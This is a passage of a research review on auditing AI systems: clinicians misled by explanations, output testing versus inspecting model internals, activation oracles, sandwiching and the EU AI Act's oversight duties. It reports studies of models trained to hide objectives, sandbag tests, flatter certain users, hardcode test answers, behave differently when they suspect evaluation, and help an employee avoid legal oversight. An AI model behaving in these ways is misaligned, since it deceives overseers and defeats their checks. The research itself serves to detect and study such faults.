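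Specialists preferred the new explanations, rating 74.3% of the listed items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the penalties changed only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model had responded incorrectly to the patient's blood sugar, the original explanation would have been faithful, and the correction would have hidden a fault from the doctors best able to recognise it. Misleading explanations of the bail model similarly persuaded law students.

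### Remedies and their costs

Changing what clinicians see may help. The two studies by Cabitza and colleagues that had good results on safety were both small. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw arguments for and against a diagnosis than when they saw a single prediction, and that their trust better matched the system's reliability. Seeing similar past cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. Both designs make clinicians compare alternatives, which probably takes longer than glancing at a heatmap.

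These gains need confirmation in larger groups. In Prinster's much larger study, physicians who saw similar X-rays usually still made the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong, so showing similar cases is not a reliable safeguard on its own.

Another remedy is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept the model's answer, for instance by asking for a first judgment or delaying the explanation. In an experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, these functions reduced reliance on wrong predictions but also on correct ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which makes the functions hard to introduce. Fok and Weld add that the extra thinking takes time and effort.

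Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the model's accuracy. When the model is right far more often than it is wrong, a forcing function that makes people equally more sceptical of right and wrong predictions will lower overall accuracy. It may still be justified if the errors it prevents are much more harmful than the ones it adds.

The evidence is also mixed on whether clinicians should make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Doing so gives them something to compare with the advice, but in one study that Jackson and colleagues review, clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The radiologists in Milan followed wrong grades about as often whether they saw the grades before or after making their first decision.

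Showing the model's uncertainty takes less work, but Jackson and colleagues found little research on it. In one study, it improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI expressed high certainty. Clinicians may have been less careful in those cases, so this remedy could fail when a model is confident but wrong.

The clinicians in Wysocki's study agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training, but general lessons may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust in it, and two others in which knowing more about AI either had no effect on performance or was associated with worse performance. Training could instead focus on the particular model. For example, radiologists could learn how often its heatmaps look sensible when its diagnosis is wrong, which they would need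 to know to judge how much to trust a sensible-looking heatmap. Researchers do not seem to have tested this kind of training.

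## Does looking inside find more than testing outputs?

A hospital can also look for a model's faults by testing only its outputs. For example, it can count a pneumothorax model's false alarms on X-rays that show a drain beside healthy lungs. This measures the fault directly, without relying on a heatmap that may be unfaithful. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), one advantage of output tests is that their results always reflect how the system would behave in practice. But a test covers only the inputs that someone tries, and nobody will collect those X-rays unless they suspect that drains are a problem.

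Internal inspection might reveal the fault earlier. An engineer who finds a feature that responds to drains and raises the pneumothorax score has reason to suspect the model before it produces a false alarm. However, the feature may be mislabeled or have too little influence to change any diagnosis. To find out, the engineer has to test the model on the same X-rays of drains and healthy lungs. Both kinds of audit therefore end with an output test and differ mainly in how the auditor chooses what to test.

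### Meeting a rare fault by chance

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden faults. Models with one of these faults, favouritism, gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Suppose a share p of conversations, say one in 1,000, involves such a researcher asking for feedback. The chance that n random conversations include at least one such conversation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

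| Random conversations tested | Chance of meeting the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, an auditor needs about 3/p random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 3,000 tests for a fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000, and about 30,000 for a fault ten times rarer. If 3,000 tests turn up nothing, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault appears in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. The auditor may also see the fault without recognizing it. For example, one enthusiastic reply looks like politeness unless the auditor knows what the model tells other people about the same work.

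Directed tests take much less work. An auditor who suspects favouritism can submit the same draft under ten different employers' names and compare the replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found a way to reach that suspicion from outputs alone. For many prompts, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in the training conversations had. With this tool, an AI auditing agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely succeeded with ordinary chat, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped.

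### The argument for access

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than the ability to query a model. Their first reason is that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system. Tests can show that a model has a fault but not that it lacks one, whereas understanding the model's computation could provide evidence that the fault is absent.

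One example is a language model that might slant its answers to suit the user's politics. To show that it doesn't, output tests can only accumulate examples of even-handed answers. If a classifier trained on the model's activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably has no information on which to base a slant. This is better evidence than a list of even-handed answers, but it isn't proof, because the information may be present in a form the classifier can't detect.

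Gradients also make the search for failures more efficient. Instead of trying inputs at random, an auditor can calculate which small change would push the model furthest towards a mistake. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 were developed this way on an open model and then reused. The 3,000 conversations are therefore the number needed for random search, the least efficient method.

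Their third reason is that a developer who knows the tests can game them by correcting the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. A language model may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the episodes of one test, which is a reason not to rely on outputs alone.

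Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. When researchers deleted remarks about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Auditors who can only send queries can't edit a model's reasoning. The suspicion may also be missing from the written reasoning. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of it in the activations at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it would benefit from the access it recommends, but the o3 result is a direct measurement. The problem is much less relevant to a chest X-ray classifier that returns only a probability.

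### Access for whom?

The main reply to this argument is that access helps only people who can use it. Kemper and Kolkman ask to whom algorithms should be transparent, and conclude that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience. *Seeing without knowing* questions whether opening a "black box" would ever be enough. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), AI auditors are expected to know about AI, statistics, data science, software engineering, business processes and law. Few radiologists or fraud analysts would meet that standard.

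Casper and colleagues accept much of this. They call deeper access "necessary but not sufficient", because audits also need technical expertise and computing power, and the available tools are not yet reliable enough for the most advanced systems. Even specialists can need help from the developer. After the evaluation group METR audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

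The argument concerns what an audit needs and the reply concerns who can carry it out, so the two are compatible. Both give a domain expert reason to work with engineers and to ask for things besides access. Goyal and colleagues treat access, data and computing power as resources that may partly replace one another, so a company that refuses to reveal a model's internals might offer more data instead. A radiologist might well prefer the data, because a thousand labelled X-rays of drains are easier to use than a file of weights.

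### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of people as auditors of a language model, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then searched for it with auditing tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found it. The tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active features helped teams identify the objective.

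The result shows that people can use a model's internals to help find an objective it has learned to hide. It provides little evidence about whether domain experts could do the same, because using the tools and recognising the objective both required training in machine learning. Knowledge of medicine or law would not have helped anyone recognise a reward model's preferences. Four teams are also too few to show how much each tool contributed.

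A second exercise from 2025 more directly supports the case for access to internals. Its target models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability in tests, so their outputs looked like those of weaker models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### An AI agent as the auditor

Human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare tools on many models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it listed ten guesses about the hidden fault. An attempt succeeded if another language model judged any guess correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools.

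| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, with many varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with many varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| The auditor sets the first words of the reply, with many varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Results of an earlier automated audit | No | 30.9% |
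| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's outputs. Their advantage came from a second language model that generated varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The five internal tools improved results on some models and worsened them on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their fault from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered the rate by about 3.5 points or slightly more.

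In one case, a sparse autoencoder clearly helped the agent audit a model that was unduly sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent identified the fault in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see the model's active features. Some of these features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which helped the agent decide what to ask about. But two of the output-only tools led to success in 15 of 16 attempts.

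Two failures show why relevant evidence may not lead to a discovery. In the first, steering towards honesty made models falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted effort pursuing these admissions. In the second, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A professional programmer might have made the connection, and domain experts ought to be able to contribute in this way, but the study did not test whether they can.

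The output-only tools' lead also has limits. Most of these tools need more control than a chat window gives, such as writing the start of the model's reply, so a lawyer using a commercial assistant might not have them. The most successful tool reached more than 80% on models trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles that training. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The agent was far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of a model's internals.

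### One fault, trained in seven ways

In exercises like these, researchers plant the fault, and how they plant it may affect how easy it is to find. In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

The researchers trained each quirk into models in seven ways. Three methods added the quirk to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that mentioned it, or pairs of better and worse answers. They used each of these with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh method altered the data in one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. This gave 61 models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally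 often when something triggered it.

They then trained 96 more models, most of them to imitate the answers of a model from the first group. They tried to detect the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompts had nothing to do with the quirks.

| How the model got its quirk | Average accuracy of the activation oracle |
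|---|---|
| Direct training | 41.1% |
| Imitating a model trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The first row is good evidence that inspection can reveal a fault before any test triggers it. A language model that read samples of the same models' ordinary output found almost nothing about most of the quirks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to output testing, though, because that language model could not choose its own questions.

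The other rows show how much the result depends on the training method. Models that behaved similarly differed several-fold in how easily the oracle could read them. The seventh method, which was more realistic, usually produced some of the hardest models to read. The ranking of the other methods changed from one quirk to another and sometimes from one base model to another, so no simple rule could correct for the difference.

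In the main tests, the oracle could also use an earlier version of the model without the quirk, and it worked from the difference between the two versions' activations. Szablewski and colleagues note that many real models have no such reference version, and that their tools for inspecting internals often performed poorly without one. They also got little useful information from sparse autoencoders.

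Success at finding planted faults is therefore weak evidence of success at finding faults that arise by themselves. This probably also holds for shortcuts planted in image models, although the study did not include any. The study's models had only about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), so the exact figures may not apply to larger models.

### Professionals and users who see only outputs

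Many people already check AI systems without seeing their internals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. Users together also see far more conversations than one auditor can, since 3,000 random conversations are a lot for an auditor but very few for a popular chatbot. But if those conversations belong to 3,000 different people, a person who gets an odd reply has nothing to compare it with, so someone has to collect and compare the reports.

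Professionals can often also check an output against independent evidence about the case. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County had information from the call and the family's records as well as the model's score, and they often sent cases for investigation when the score was wrongly low. Checking outputs therefore helped them catch errors in individual cases, but there is no sign that it helped them audit the model as a whole.

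The audit of skin-cancer classifiers used both the models' internals and their outputs. Engineers needed the models' weights to train the image generators. The test that confirmed the effect of colour used only outputs, so an auditor without the weights could have run it too, but might not have thought to test colour.

The main trials with clinicians, lawyers and fraud analysts do not show whether looking inside a model finds more faults than testing its outputs. The researchers chose the cases, so the experts without explanations could not test the model on their own inputs. The dog-breed experiments had the same limitation.

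A fair comparison would give two groups of radiologists the same faulty model, the same number of hours and an engineer to help them. One group could run any X-rays through the model, while the other would see heatmaps or named features for a fixed set. Researchers would count the real faults each group found and the false alarms it raised about a sound model. The first group would probably find more of the shortcuts that radiologists already worry about, such as drains. The second might find more of the cues that nobody would think to test, if the display showed them in a form a radiologist could recognise.

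## What do these results mean for scalable oversight?

Researchers could score those two groups of radiologists against a list of the model's faults, but nobody will have such a list for a system more capable than its supervisors. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study that situation with existing models. The design, called sandwiching, uses a model that is better at a task than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people supervise the model using the assistance researchers want to test, and the specialists only grade the result. If the supervisors come close to what specialists would have achieved, the same assistance might work on tasks that no specialist can grade.

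### Sandwiching in practice

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialist exams or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. Answer keys replaced the specialists. The researchers hired five people for each task and excluded one from each group who did far better unaided than the others and so did not fit the role of a less able supervisor.

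| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but they became overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false statements because they didn't know enough to check them.

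The participants saw the correct answer after each question, an advantage real supervisors would not have. They could not inspect the model's internals, so the experiment shows what conversation can achieve but not whether seeing the internals would help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to software development, where users describe the program they want but cannot review the code the model writes.

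### How the expert studies differ

The studies of doctors, lawyers and fraud analysts resemble sandwiching because a person supervises a model with some assistance, and researchers with better information grade the outcome. Jabbour's trial comes closest, because its clinicians did not specialize in reading X-rays. But many of the other professionals could judge the answer directly. The breast radiologists in Milan, for example, were usually right without help.

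The models were also mostly narrow classifiers that returned a label or a score, and the experts could not question them. Bowman's participants exchanged about 11 messages with the model per exam question and restarted the conversation twice on average, which let them check whether it gave the same answer again. Those working on the stories asked for quotations and looked them up, which is the kind of quick check the verification argument relies on. An expert reading a heatmap cannot repeat a question or ask for a quotation to look up.

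### If experts miss errors on familiar work

The pessimistic inference is that displays which barely help experts with familiar tasks will help even less with tasks that are beyond them. Suppose a radiologist recognizes a share *k* of a model's errors from the X-ray alone, and a display exposes a share *d* of the remaining errors. The radiologist then catches

*k* + (1 − *k*)*d*

of the errors. If *k* is 50% and *d* is 10%, that comes to 55%. If the task becomes so hard that *k* falls to zero, only the 10% is left. Even that may be too optimistic, because people need some of the same knowledge to recognize a bad explanation. A heatmap that highlights the collarbones looks odd only to someone who knows that pneumonia is in the lungs.

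This argument is convincing for single answers but weaker for an audit of the whole model. Nearly all the law students who saw that the bail model used race and gender rejected it, although they could not check any of its predictions. Supervisors of a more capable system might reject it in the same way if they had an accurate account of what it relied on.

But the further a system surpasses its supervisors' knowledge, the more often its valid cues will look strange to them. Google's panel could not say whether pale eyelid margins were a real sign of high blood sugar or the classifier was at fault. A system that outperformed the whole profession would probably use many cues that experts couldn't judge, and supervisors who rejected every unfamiliar one would lose much of the system's benefit.

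More time should help, as it probably did in the skin-cancer audit. The case for training is weaker so far, because general lessons about AI have done little to improve clinicians' performance. Neither can make up for information missing from the display, so a lot depends on whether newer tools are more informative.

### Asking a second model

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders both put a language model's activations into words, which makes them look well suited to people without technical training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, explain how an oracle answers a question, such as what goal the other model is pursuing. A program records activations from the model under study and puts placeholders for them in front of the question. As the oracle processes each placeholder, the program adds the recorded activation *v* to the oracle's own activation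 *h*, after rescaling *v* to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), the program stretches it to (0, 5) and adds it to h, giving (3, 9). The oracle then answers as it would any other question. It learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers, such as which instructions the other model had received or which words came next in a text.

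The researchers measured accuracy on models with planted secrets, including some that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. For those models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used internals. That is a large improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. It also tends to answer even when it has little evidence, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

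The natural language autoencoder does not need known answers, because its training rewards descriptions from which a second network can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the rebuilt activations as

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

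A score of 0 means the descriptions are no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The networks in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Well before the model began its answer, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user was really a native speaker of that language. This clue led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A layperson could have understood the clue, but only the developer could search the training data.

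Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test on a model with a planted hidden motive. An AI auditor that could read the descriptions identified the motive 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The descriptions helped, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

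Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released. Depending on the model, 76% to 93% of the claims contradicted the text the model was reading or had no support in it. For one sentence about a musician's real name, the description contained several different invented names. However, a separate language model that saw only the descriptions could answer simple questions about the text, such as its topic, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

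Descriptions can be useful even when they are false because, as Šekrst and Geld argue, they only have to identify the activation. If the text is about Korean historical records, a description that names a chronicle the text never mentions still points to the right subject. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders, false and unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such claims in their own models was roughly constant but substantial.

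Both groups used a language model to judge the claims, but a claim with no support in the text could still describe something the audited model had inferred. A reader cannot easily check such claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words. A lawyer, who has learned to look for the decisive detail, would have to read these descriptions in almost the opposite way from usual.

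### Does a description predict what the model will do?

An account of a model's reasons should help people predict how the model would respond if its input changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents in place of people. Each agent saw a case with a proposed edit and estimated whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code 26 times out of 30, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

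None of the three tools improved the agents' predictions about either of the two models studied, whichever of three companies' models served as the agent. The tools improved some answers but misled the agents about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant cue and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. The agents had to guess at the connection, as would a domain expert. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also found that rebuilding activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

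A fluent answer is easier to read than a heatmap, but it requires the expert to trust a second model. Medical knowledge is little help to a doctor deciding whether to believe an oracle's account of a diagnostic system. Someone has to test the description by intervening on the original model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model that was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned the edited description back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, but a doctor could not have run the test without an engineer.

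### What people without technical training can do

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with lay users. It lets people run such interventions in a web browser. For each layer of a language model, the screen shows the words closest to that layer's activations. Users can drag an activation from one sentence into another. If they move the right activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, the model completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome".

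In the study, 61 people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens or an established teaching tool that explains how language models are built. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people in the other group. PatchLens users scored lower on a knowledge test (7.4 out of 13, against 8.7) and rated their own understanding slightly higher, but both differences could be due to chance.

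These results show that lay people can carry out an intervention, but the study didn't test whether they can find a fault. An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students suggests they might struggle to check what they find. Most found something interesting in the model's layers, such as signs of a gender stereotype, but had trouble designing experiments to show whether it was a general pattern. One was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Lincroft and colleagues also point out that a researcher learns something when an intervention changes nothing, but a beginner can't tell whether that is a real result or a broken tool.

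Other tools for exploring features have had testers with more technical backgrounds. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested its feature descriptions on 24 AI practitioners, and *ConceptViz* (2025) recruited 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models.

### Dividing the work

If experts can recognize a bad reason but cannot design the experiment, it makes sense to give each part of an audit to whoever does it best. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the work could go as follows:

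1. Engineers or an AI agent find the features that most affect the model's score and collect X-rays that activate each one.
2. A radiologist looks at the X-rays, says what they have in common and judges whether a sound model should rely on it.
3. Engineers or an agent alter the cue or switch off the feature, and measure whether the diagnosis changes.

The radiologist's step has two parts, and only one of them, judging what a model should rely on, clearly needs a professional. The first step must produce a short list, which may be feasible. Wesp and colleagues kept only ten sparse features from their image models and still recovered 87.8% of the performance on later tasks.

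AI agents are making the last step much easier. Testing whether a model depends on chest drains requires knowing which X-rays contain one, and a widely used public dataset did not record this. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent designed a drain detector that trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card. It found every drain in the test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. With labels like these, a hospital can compare a model's performance on X-rays with and without drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which a pneumothorax model had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. A radiologist can see what that gap means for untreated patients without looking at any activations.

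Agents can do similar work on language models. A pipeline built by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looks for unexpected behaviour, runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts and writes a short explanation, for about $1 to $2 per case. In one case, a model helped an employee avoid legal oversight, and the agent traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A compliance lawyer could judge that finding and check it against the measured results of the edits. The explanation covers which part of the prompt mattered, not what happened inside the model, but that may be all the lawyer needs.

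The work can be divided in other ways, and each has a characteristic weakness.

| Who proposes the cue | Who judges whether it is legitimate | What the team is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The expert, from experience | The expert | Cues that nobody suspects |
| Software, from the model's features | The expert | Cues that no clear feature represents |
| An AI agent | The agent, whose report an expert reviews | Anything the agent left out or misjudged |

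The last arrangement takes the least of the expert's time, and some research leaves the expert out entirely. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* used automatically flagged features to train an X-ray model not to rely on them. The model's accuracy on the group of images it had handled worst rose to the maximum the researchers thought achievable. This is encouraging for shortcuts that a language model can recognize. For less familiar cues, it would be safer to show the expert the original images as well as the agent's report, and to combine the first two arrangements so that each can catch what the other misses.

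These projects tested parts of the process rather than a complete team. The skin-cancer audit came closest to testing one, but it had no comparison group. Giving the same set of models, some sound and some faulty, to teams with and without a dermatologist would show how much the dermatologist adds.

### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will soon require many organizations to rely on human overseers. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,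 training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them earlier in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and assisting judges | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

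Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so a model like the online retailer's may fall outside the duty.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that overseers can do what the Act calls for. People with their own information about a case can often override a bad output, as the child-protection workers in Allegheny County did. It is much less certain that a display will enable them to interpret an output correctly, since heatmaps did not make the biased model in Jabbour's trial safe to use. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either, since the clinicians in Pavia knew some predictions were wrong and still usually agreed with the model.

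The Act does not require providers to show overseers a model's internals, and it might be better to give overseers independent evidence about each case. The details will depend partly on technical standards, most of which were unfinished in October 2026. Those standards could require providers to include known errors in a trial and report how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.
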